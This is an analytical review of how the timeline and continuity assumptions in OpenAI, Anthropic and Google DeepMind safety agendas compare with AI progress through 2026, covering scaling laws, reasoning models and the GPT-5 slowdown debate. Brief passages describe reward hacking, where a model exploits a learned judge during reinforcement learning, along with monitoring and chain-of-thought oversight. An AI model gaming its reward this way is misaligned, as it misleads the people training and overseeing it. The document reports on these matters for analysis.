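# How frontier AI labs' timeline assumptions have fared against measured progress through 2026

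## What the labs' safety agendas assumed about dates and pace

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each has published a safety agenda, an account of how it plans to make much more capable systems safe. The agenda includes the lab's research plans and the framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do.

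Every safety agenda assumes something about when very capable AI will arrive and how steadily its capabilities will improve before then. A research programme that needs twenty years is little help if the systems it is meant for arrive in five. A lab can learn from each model how to handle the next only if the next is not too different. The three labs put their views on this in writing between 2023 and 2025, with varying care, and the wording matters because different kinds of statement can turn out wrong in different ways.

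A forecast is a statement that something will probably happen by a date. A planning assumption is a possibility that a lab prepares for without calling it likely. A deadline is a date by which a lab aims to finish a piece of its own work. A continuity premise is an assumption, with no date attached, that capabilities will rise without large jumps. A planning assumption easily becomes a forecast when a writer drops a "could", as Anthropic did in March 2025 with its own chief executive's words.

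### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) gives the most explicit statement of a lab's assumptions about AI progress. It sets out Google DeepMind's technical agenda for preventing harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. The agenda concentrates on misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend. The paper lists five assumptions about how AI will develop and ties each to choices in the agenda.

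DeepMind's safety agenda addresses "Exceptional AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The word "skilled" is important to this definition. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, the interviewer Daniel Filan pointed out that someone who learns the basics of juggling is already better at it than 99% of people. Albanie, who did much of the work on the agenda's assumptions, replied that the comparison group is people who have the skill, so for juggling perhaps those who can already keep three balls in the air. The agenda does not cover superintelligence, a far higher level.

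The first assumption is that the current paradigm continues. Shah and colleagues mean that developers will keep getting better systems from more computation and data, learning and search, and algorithms that use all of these more efficiently. The definition is loose enough that, as Albanie told Filan, replacing the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, would not break the assumption, though uploading human brains would. The evidence is mostly that the computation in the largest training runs had risen about fourfold a year, and that an analysis by the research group Epoch AI found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was feasible by 2030. The agenda therefore builds on machine learning as developers now practise it. It looks for good training feedback, ways to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, and monitors that need little computation and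 pass suspicious cases to ones that need more.

The next assumption is that there is no human ceiling, meaning that AI capabilities will keep improving after they match those of the best people. Chess engines are the old example (the best had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882), and Shah and colleagues report that they looked for a principled reason why general systems should stall at parity and found none. If they are right, people alone cannot supervise such systems. The agenda therefore relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge AI systems. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to help a human judge them.

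The third assumption is about dates. Shah and colleagues find it "plausible" that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, but they call themselves "highly uncertain" about timelines and give no probability. The forecasts they review vary widely. Successive surveys of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, then by 2060, then by 2047, and a study of 95 older predictions found experts no more reliable than anyone else.

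Because of this uncertainty, the paper proposes what it calls an "anytime" approach. In computer science, an anytime algorithm returns a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one if it runs longer. If Exceptional AGI might come in 2030 or in 2050, a lab cannot schedule its safety work to mature in the right year, so it needs protections that it could put in place quickly at any moment and improve in the meantime. In practice, that favours methods that fit the existing process of training and deploying models. The reasoning also relies on the paradigm assumption, since tools made for today's process lose much of their value if the process changes.

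The agenda leaves out work that might give firmer guarantees but needs many years, such as formal methods or the theory of agents, though Shah and colleagues think it worth funding. If AGI turns out to be decades away, leaving it out will look like a mistake. Albanie said the lab keeps its portfolio somewhat diverse for this reason, including options that would make little sense in the fastest scenarios.

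The fourth assumption is that progress may accelerate, because AI systems that do research could help build better AI systems, which do more research. Shah and colleagues base this argument on a standard growth model, in which the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at the rate θ·A^(−β)·I^λ. Here I is research effort, θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then I = cA and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The estimates they cite put the ratio λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also ignores the computing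 power that experiments need, which makes acceleration look more likely, and holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes it look less likely. Shah and colleagues call acceleration "plausible", which seems to be about as strong a claim as this evidence supports. If progress does accelerate, AI may have to take over a growing share of safety research so that safety work speeds up too.

Last is approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data. Shah and colleagues do not claim that capabilities rise smoothly over time. If automated researchers did ten years of work in one, capabilities could shoot up in that year and the assumption would still hold, because research effort had shot up as well. They also tolerate some surprises, provided that these are:

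- not too large, so that a model does not go from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step
- not too frequent, so that emergency responses remain affordable
- not too general, so that a leap in one skill leaves other skills as bottlenecks

Because of this assumption, the lab thinks it can test its methods on each generation of models and catch mistaken beliefs along the way, and it plans only for the capabilities that the next few rounds of scaling might bring. Filan worried that iteration sounded hard if everything was happening very fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues answer that safety researchers will have AI help too, so a leap that looks sudden in months should look ordinary relative to the amount of thinking that went into preparing for it. That holds only if AI speeds up safety work about as much as it speeds up capabilities work. They expect this in the near term and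 say it is hard to predict after that.

### OpenAI

OpenAI set out its premises in several posts. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) already contained the central idea, which was to use experiments to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) In February 2023, chief executive Sam Altman described the company's broader view in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

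Altman gave no date for AGI in a passage that the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, reproduced under the title *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future" and that progress "could hit a wall". Many at OpenAI, he said, thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow climb to more powerful systems. If AGI came early, labs might coordinate more easily, and there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that a sudden advance could exploit at once. The slow climb would give researchers time to find out by experiment what works. One commenter on the forum replied that short timelines help coordination only if the labs do coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT had instead sped up the race.

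This preference led OpenAI to adopt a policy of releasing successively stronger systems, so that it and everyone else could adjust gradually. Measurements can't refute a preference, but events may not match it, and Altman half expected that they wouldn't. He wrote that even if the transition began slowly, OpenAI expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly".

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) set the only real deadline in these documents. In it, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. For planning purposes, the post assumed that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike wrote that they were very unsure how fast the technology would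 develop, so they had chosen the harder target of systems much smarter than people, rather than AGI.

They planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it align later systems. The plan works only if AI progresses gradually enough that there is a period when it can do alignment research about as well as a person but is not yet far beyond human control. The post leaves this assumption unstated. Sutskever and Leike acknowledged that success was not guaranteed, and they set an unusually concrete standard for it, which was to convince the machine learning and safety communities with evidence and arguments.

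By 2025 the continuity premise was explicit. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as "a discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if AGI comes all at once, a lab can only rehearse for the moment and should treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to deserve. OpenAI cited its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as an example. It now reasoned that if AGI comes gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use.

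The change of mind was less recent than this suggests, since Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum" in 2023. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, also disputed the history, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

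Calendar time matters more to OpenAI's continuity premise than to Google DeepMind's. OpenAI supports gradual release partly because it gives society time to adapt. A burst of automated research could shorten that time and remove much of the benefit OpenAI wanted, while leaving Google DeepMind's premise intact. In the 2025 post, OpenAI also forecast that the transformative impact of AGI would start "within a few years" and admitted that it might be wrong about how progress would unfold.

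### Anthropic

Anthropic started with a cautious, clearly labelled planning assumption. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) said AI's impact, comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, could begin to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". The company conceded that nearly everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". It claimed only that there was enough evidence to "seriously prepare".

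In October 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a nearer date in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI might do. He introduced the term "powerful AI" and wrote that it "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take "much longer". He then set timing aside and assumed for the sake of the essay that it would come reasonably soon. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* kept the hedge in the headline.

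Five months later, Anthropic answered a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the web post announcing the submission, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post changes an earliest date to an expected one and shortens the window from the end of 2027 to early that year. It also credits the statement to Amodei's essay, where the sentence on timing is much weaker. But the submission's introduction also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

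A fair assessment of Anthropic would consider all of these sentences, not only the boldest or the mildest. The "We expect" statement is a forecast, and Anthropic published it under its own name on its website.

The definition of powerful AI also changed between the essay and the submission. Both March 2025 texts describe a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface open to a person doing digital work. It can also work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Amodei's original 2024 definition was stronger, and a system could fall well short of it while meeting the 2025 one. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and more skilled at computer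 work than the most capable people in the world. It could also run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The submission kept his summary phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but left the copies and the speed out of its list.

Neither matches Exceptional AGI. A Nobel laureate is far above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, so Anthropic gave the earlier date for what looks like the more capable system.

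### What would count against each claim

The forecast in Anthropic's web post fails if no AI system has all four properties by some time in the spring of 2027. OpenAI's "within a few years" is too vague to set a specific date for judging it.

Planning assumptions are harder to refute. If 2031 arrives without Exceptional AGI, that won't show that Google DeepMind was wrong to call 2030 plausible, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that a householder was wrong to buy fire insurance. The assumption would be harder to defend if evidence available at the time showed that the chance was too small to justify neglecting slower research. An assumption can also fail if events move faster than the lab prepared for. Anthropic's submission was also stating a planning assumption when it said "could emerge as soon as", although a reader in government might well have taken it as a stronger claim.

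OpenAI's deadline was for its own work, and slow progress in AI would not have been an excuse for missing it. Meeting the deadline would not have helped much if superintelligence had come first.

A large jump across many capabilities at once, out of proportion to the inputs, would be evidence against the assumption that AI progress is continuous, as would a series of smaller jumps too frequent to handle. Fast progress alone is not enough. OpenAI's version of the assumption also requires that lessons from one system arrive in time for the next and still apply to it.

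Google DeepMind's paradigm assumption comes closest to an ordinary forecast, since its supporting evidence extends to about 2030, and Shah and colleagues name two ways it could fail. Progress could slow indefinitely to a very slow pace before AI becomes dangerous. Much of the research would then lose its relevance, but the danger would too. A new paradigm could also replace the present one, and they write that they would then have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach.

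| Lab | Document | Date | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | February 2023 | AGI "could happen soon or far in the future" | Planning assumption |
| Anthropic | *Core views on AI safety* | March 2023 | Impact could begin "perhaps in the coming decade" | Planning assumption |
| OpenAI | *Introducing Superalignment* | July 2023 | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Planning assumption |
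| OpenAI | *Introducing Superalignment* | July 2023 | Solve the core technical challenges "in four years" | Deadline |
| Anthropic | *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take "much longer" | Planning assumption |
| Anthropic | Submission to the White House | March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Planning assumption |
| Anthropic | Submission to the White House | March 2025 | "will be built during this Administration" | Forecast |
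| Anthropic | Web post on the submission | March 2025 | "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast |
| OpenAI | *How we think about safety and alignment* | 2025 | First AGI is "one point along a series of systems" | Continuity premise |
| OpenAI | *How we think about safety and alignment* | 2025 | Transformative impact to start "within a few years" | Forecast |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | Current paradigm continues "for the foreseeable future" | Forecast, to about 2030 |
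| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | Capabilities beyond human level are "a serious possibility" | Planning assumption |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | Powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible" | Planning assumption |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | Accelerating growth through automated research is "plausible" | Planning assumption |
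| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | No "large discontinuous jumps" relative to inputs | Continuity premise |

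## Reasoning models and the 2025 debate over a slowdown

Google DeepMind assumes in its agenda that the current paradigm will keep producing more capable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic implicitly assume much the same. In late 2024 and through 2025, critics argued that this assumption was failing because progress had begun to slow. During the same period, the labs turned to reasoning models, which improve in a somewhat different way from earlier language models. The success of reasoning models is evidence against the critics' argument only if these models belong to the paradigm the labs had assumed would continue.

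### What scaling meant in 2023

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model, a neural network, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. In 2023, scaling mostly meant doing more pretraining, with larger networks, more text and more chips.

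Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that, with a well-chosen network size and enough data, a language model's loss follows L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C is the amount of computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The loss followed this formula across eight orders of magnitude of computation with no sign of deviation, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it would have to level off eventually.

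Later work mostly agreed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found exponents near 0.05 in almost every study that fitted this simple formula. Since nobody can predict human writing perfectly, some researchers subtract the lowest loss any model could reach. One such fit in the survey has an exponent of about 0.154 for the remaining loss, which means that ten times the computation reduces it by about 30%.

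According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss using a formula with a floor, a level below which more computation cannot reduce the loss. It made the prediction shortly after training began, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the prediction was accurate. A lab that can do this knows roughly what loss a training run will reach before paying for it.

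The scaling law doesn't predict exactly what a model will be able to do. Shah and colleagues cite work showing that average performance across many benchmarks is fairly predictable from computation, but a model with a good average can still be weak at a particular skill, such as coding. The law also predicts diminishing returns, because each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Showing that scaling has stopped working therefore requires evidence that returns are worse than the law predicts, not just that they are shrinking.

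### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, news stories began to describe disappointment inside the labs. In Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival lab, said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Three unnamed sources also described delays and poor results at several labs trying to beat GPT-4. Developers had used up the easily accessible text, and long training runs were prone to hardware failures.

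A Bloomberg News story, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, gave more detail. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over its predecessor, and it did badly on kinds of coding questions it had not been trained on. A new version of Google's Gemini fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older Opus, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost.

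These reports relied on anonymous sources and compared results with hopes. They contained no loss figures, so readers couldn't tell whether the scaling law had failed or people had expected more than it predicted. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, said in a podcast that Bloomberg quoted that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe" but "empirical regularities". He said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would.

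### How a reasoning model works

By then OpenAI had released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, though it kept most of the method to itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest model in that paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows the core of the technique, which is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. DeepSeek took an ordinary pretrained model and repeated the following loop:

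1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question with one numerical answer or a coding task with test cases. A template tells it to write out its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
2. Have the model write 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 later in training).
3. Score every attempt by fixed rules. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does the right layout. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
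4. Compare each attempt's reward r with the others for the same problem, by computing A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
5. Adjust the network so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. A cap limits each adjustment, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right layout, each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Correct attempts are rarer here, so each one has a stronger effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from. The method works on problems the model can already solve some of the time, so it needs a good pretrained model.

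During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, also grew much longer, although no rule rewarded length. The model began to go back over its steps, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Each token takes computation to generate, so a longer chain lets the model use more computation on a hard problem.

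OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had already shown o1's AIME score rising smoothly with the computation used for reinforcement learning and for answering each question. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy require repeatedly multiplying the computation, much as in pretraining.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems. o1 solved 74% when it gave one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. The last gain needed the scoring function as well as the extra answers. According to *RL for LLMs reasoning* (2026), slides from Stanford's CS224R course, simple majority voting stops helping before 100 samples, because extra answers are useful only if something can pick out a good one.

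OpenAI's next reasoning model was o3. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed its improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. Its most striking early result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples. Over four years, larger GPT models had raised scores from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times the computation.

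That result has two weaknesses. OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, far below the preview but at least eight times GPT-4o's score.

Observers disagreed at first about what kind of system this was. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, suggested in the ARC Prize post that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought when answering, probably with another model judging them, though he called this speculation. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, argued for a simpler account of o1, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to try, check and abandon ideas within a single chain of thought, with no separate search algorithm. DeepSeek's results made the simpler account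 more plausible, at least for o1, because DeepSeek got similar behaviour from the loop above without adding a search procedure.

### GPT-4.5 and the return on a larger model

The 2025 argument that AI progress was slowing began with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February and had previously called Orion. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation to pretrain it as it had for GPT-4, and many people saw little improvement for the money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI judged the model worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and that "from OpenAI's perspective, this is a big disaster".

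Part of the disappointment came from comparison with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took roughly a hundredfold increase in computation, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5* on the Effective Altruism Forum. If progress depends on the logarithm of computation, a tenfold increase is only half of such a step.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow replied more directly by comparing GPT-4.5 with a scaling trend. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Because the models came out so close together, better algorithms probably explain little of the difference between them. tmychow used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation, then projected from GPT-4's scores to those of a model with ten times the computation. GPT-4.5's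 scores were on or slightly above the trend.

This is good evidence that larger pretraining runs still helped, but weaker evidence that they helped as much as they should have. GPT-4.5 was released about two years after GPT-4, and Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, GPT-4.5 should have gained the equivalent of another factor of eight from better methods, on top of its tenfold increase in raw computation. If it had used those methods well, it should have been clearly above a trend based on raw computation alone. The Llama estimate also comes from a single family of models, so it can't settle the matter. A fair conclusion is that pretraining still worked, but in early 2025 it was no longer the best way to spend another hundred million dollars.

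### GPT-5 as a disappointment

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and the slowdown argument reached a much wider audience. People had been expecting a model with that name since late 2023, and each previous whole-number model in the series had used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. The publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue that pattern. GPT-5 was instead a family of models with a router that chose which one should answer each question.

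The essay *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* argues that the launch was botched but the models were good. It rates the two stronger versions, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro, as the best available in their classes, and notes that use of OpenAI's models rose after the release. People in Washington were nevertheless deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AGI was no longer a worry. The essay suggests that this may have suited officials who wanted AI policy to focus on market share.

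A month later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was very likely trained with less computation than its predecessor. This undermined the idea that GPT-5 had tested the scaling law, because OpenAI had built a smaller model and put more into post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI explained the choice with a rough example. A developer might have spent about $200 million on pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The factor of ten is a rough estimate, because the true saving depends on the benchmark and Epoch AI had little data. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large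 as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time while Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding.

Epoch AI inferred its estimate from outside the company, and the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research was probably still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as it put less computation into the final run.

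If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 isn't evidence that a much larger model would have disappointed. But Epoch AI's explanation partly supports the critics, since OpenAI moved away from larger pretraining runs precisely because they had become a worse use of money. Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation, even though the computation in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The models trained with the most computation were often not the best. This complicates Google DeepMind's supporting evidence, which relied on the growth of the largest runs.

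Models from 2026 make it hard to argue that progress stopped in August 2025. In May 2026, after the evaluation group METR published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Gary Marcus tried to calm people down in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. That is a fair answer to claims that progress has suddenly accelerated, but it also counts against a slowdown, because a plateau in 2025 would have left Mythos below the trend.

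### The cost of learning and of answering

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised an economic objection. He argued that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently, and that much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from using more computation for each answer. If so, the gains of 2024 and 2025 might be expensive to repeat.

DeepSeek's figures show why the training could be inefficient. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In DeepSeek's loop, 16 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each could use more than 500,000 tokens and produce only 16 scores. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them.

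The counterargument is that reinforcement learning started from a very small base. Epoch AI estimates that before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times more computation in pretraining than in post-training. Tripling the computation used in post-training was at least as useful as tripling it in pretraining and required far less additional computation, however little the model learned from each token.

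Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could multiply the computation for this kind of post-training by ten every four months. Starting from 1% of the pretraining budget, post-training would match pretraining in eight months, and further large increases would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that growth at the existing rate probably couldn't last much more than another year. It expected labs to return to larger training runs overall, and forecast that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-4.5. Ord and Epoch AI agreed that the period of inexpensive gains would be short, but differed over how much progress to expect afterward.

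At the end of 2024, the cost of running reasoning models looked alarming. ARC Prize tested o3's preview on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and estimated that it cost about $26 per puzzle at the setting that scored 75.7% and $4,560 at the setting that scored 87.5%, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. Chollet nevertheless expected costs to fall quickly, and they did. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle, which is less than the estimate for a person and almost 9,000 times cheaper than o3's best result.

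ARC-AGI-1 probably exaggerates the decline in price, because it is a famous benchmark that developers have had years to work on. Even so, it shows that a high price one year is poor evidence of a high price the next. Reasoning also reduces some costs, because a smaller model that thinks for longer can replace a bigger one, and DeepSeek used its large reasoning model to train smaller models, which then outperformed their original versions.

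Ord's objection is strongest for new abilities. When a lab first reaches a level of performance by spending heavily on each answer, few people can afford to use it, so measured capability rises before the economic effects appear. This partly helps safety teams, because if the lab pays to test the expensive setting, they can preview what a cheap model may do a year or two later.

### Whether the gains stop at checkable tasks

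Marcus has a different complaint. He thinks much of the recent advance came from combining language models with symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. These methods work best in coding and mathematics, he argues, so impressive results in a few technical fields are weak evidence of general intelligence. He also objects that METR's headline results require success only half the time, and that a system that fails the other half is a long way from replacing a worker.

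The early evidence supports him on where the gains were largest. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Physics questions require more step-by-step work, while a biology question may depend on whether the model knows a fact. When people compared answers to open-ended prompts, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was poor at writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought.

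DeepSeek tried to fix these problems in the final DeepSeek-R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning and a second round of reinforcement learning on general requests. This showed that the method extends beyond checkable answers, but it is harder to use there because a program can't mark an essay right or wrong. DeepSeek therefore trained reward models, which are networks that estimate how helpful or safe an answer is. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared.

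Rewards from a learned judge worked, but only when used briefly. DeepSeek used them in just the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training risked reward hacking, where a model scores well without giving better answers. A learned judge is easier to fool than rules for checking arithmetic, and more training gives the model more chances to exploit the judge's errors. The limit therefore seems to be the quality of the grader, which becomes a bigger problem gradually as answers get harder to grade.

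The claim that gains are "confined" to checkable tasks is therefore too strong, but the gains are uneven, which could matter a great deal for the safety agendas. In 2023, OpenAI planned to automate alignment research, where it is often unclear what a right answer would look like. If reasoning models improve fastest where answers are easy to check, they may become excellent programmers well before they can reliably judge whether another AI system is safe.

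### Whether the paradigm continued or the word stretched

The belief in 2023 that larger pretraining runs alone would keep producing the best models was wrong. Chollet wrote in the o3 post that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". He thought progress now depended on new ideas. A sceptic could say that the labs' premise failed in 2024 and that they kept defending it by calling the new method part of the old paradigm.

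Google DeepMind's definition doesn't quite support that charge, because it includes search as well as learning. Shah and colleagues give the example of a 2016 Go-playing system that combined reinforcement learning with search at answering time. They also cite a 2021 study of similar game-playing programs, which found that one could trade computation in training for computation at answering time and keep the same level of play. Reasoning models clearly fit this definition. They apply these ideas to language, starting from a pretrained network, improving through the same kind of gradual adjustment, and getting better with more computation.

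Albanie told Filan that the section on the paradigm dated from late 2024, after OpenAI had announced o1, so its definition was likely to include reasoning models. That makes it less impressive as a prediction. Still, the labs didn't invent a broader paradigm to save themselves from embarrassment, because its main ideas were older. Shah and colleagues took them largely from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods based on computation, mainly learning and search, win in the long run.

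A harder problem is that the definition rules out very little. Besides brain uploads, the only example Albanie could suggest of something outside it was something like the old expert systems, built from logical rules without learning or search. Evolutionary algorithms would count as part of the paradigm. When Filan asked about an idealised reasoner that updated its beliefs by probability theory and improved with more computation, Albanie said it would mean seriously revisiting parts of the agenda, but then agreed that some of the methods might carry over. Filan noted that a narrow assumption justifies more research but is easier to prove wrong, and Albanie placed this one among the looser assumptions in the agenda.

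Marcus's criticism may hold against people who believe in pure scaling, but it is weaker against DeepMind. Shah and colleagues count external tools, and agents that developers build by putting software around a language model, as part of the current paradigm. Their assumption is therefore still correct if code interpreters and verifiers explain most of the progress since 2024, as Marcus suspects.

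It is easier to test whether the paradigm has stalled. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 resembles the indefinitely slow progress that Shah and colleagues said would falsify their assumption. The current paradigm, as they define it, has kept producing gains. Reasoning models confirm the assumption but also show that it is weak, because a lab could be right about it and still not know which method would produce the next advance.

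A safety agenda needs methods that keep working when the models change. Shah and colleagues treated reasoning models as somewhat more capable chatbots and expected the same broad approach to apply. They also saw a use for reasoning models as slow, careful monitors of other AI systems. OpenAI hoped to read the chain of thought for signs of manipulation. This was a new opportunity for oversight, but it works only if the written reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reached its answer.

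At least one part of the agenda has held up less well. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that long reasoning while answering might change a model's concepts, and with them its goals. They thought current models were much too weak at learning new concepts on the fly, and cited ARC-AGI, a test of that skill that is easy for people and hard for AI. This was defensible when the paper came out in April 2025, since The Decoder reported that the released o3 scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But o3's preview had already done well on the original puzzles, and with Gemini at 98%, those puzzles now offer little reassurance that models lack this skill. A high score doesn't mean that a model's goals are drifting, but the reason for postponing the problem needs another look. Shah and colleagues themselves advised monitoring this ability.

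### The dissent that remains

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 report in Alliancy, a French business publication. Benchmark gains don't refute him, because a system can improve on tests for years and still lack something essential. But they mean his claim is now about where progress will end, and it offers little help in predicting what next year's models can do.

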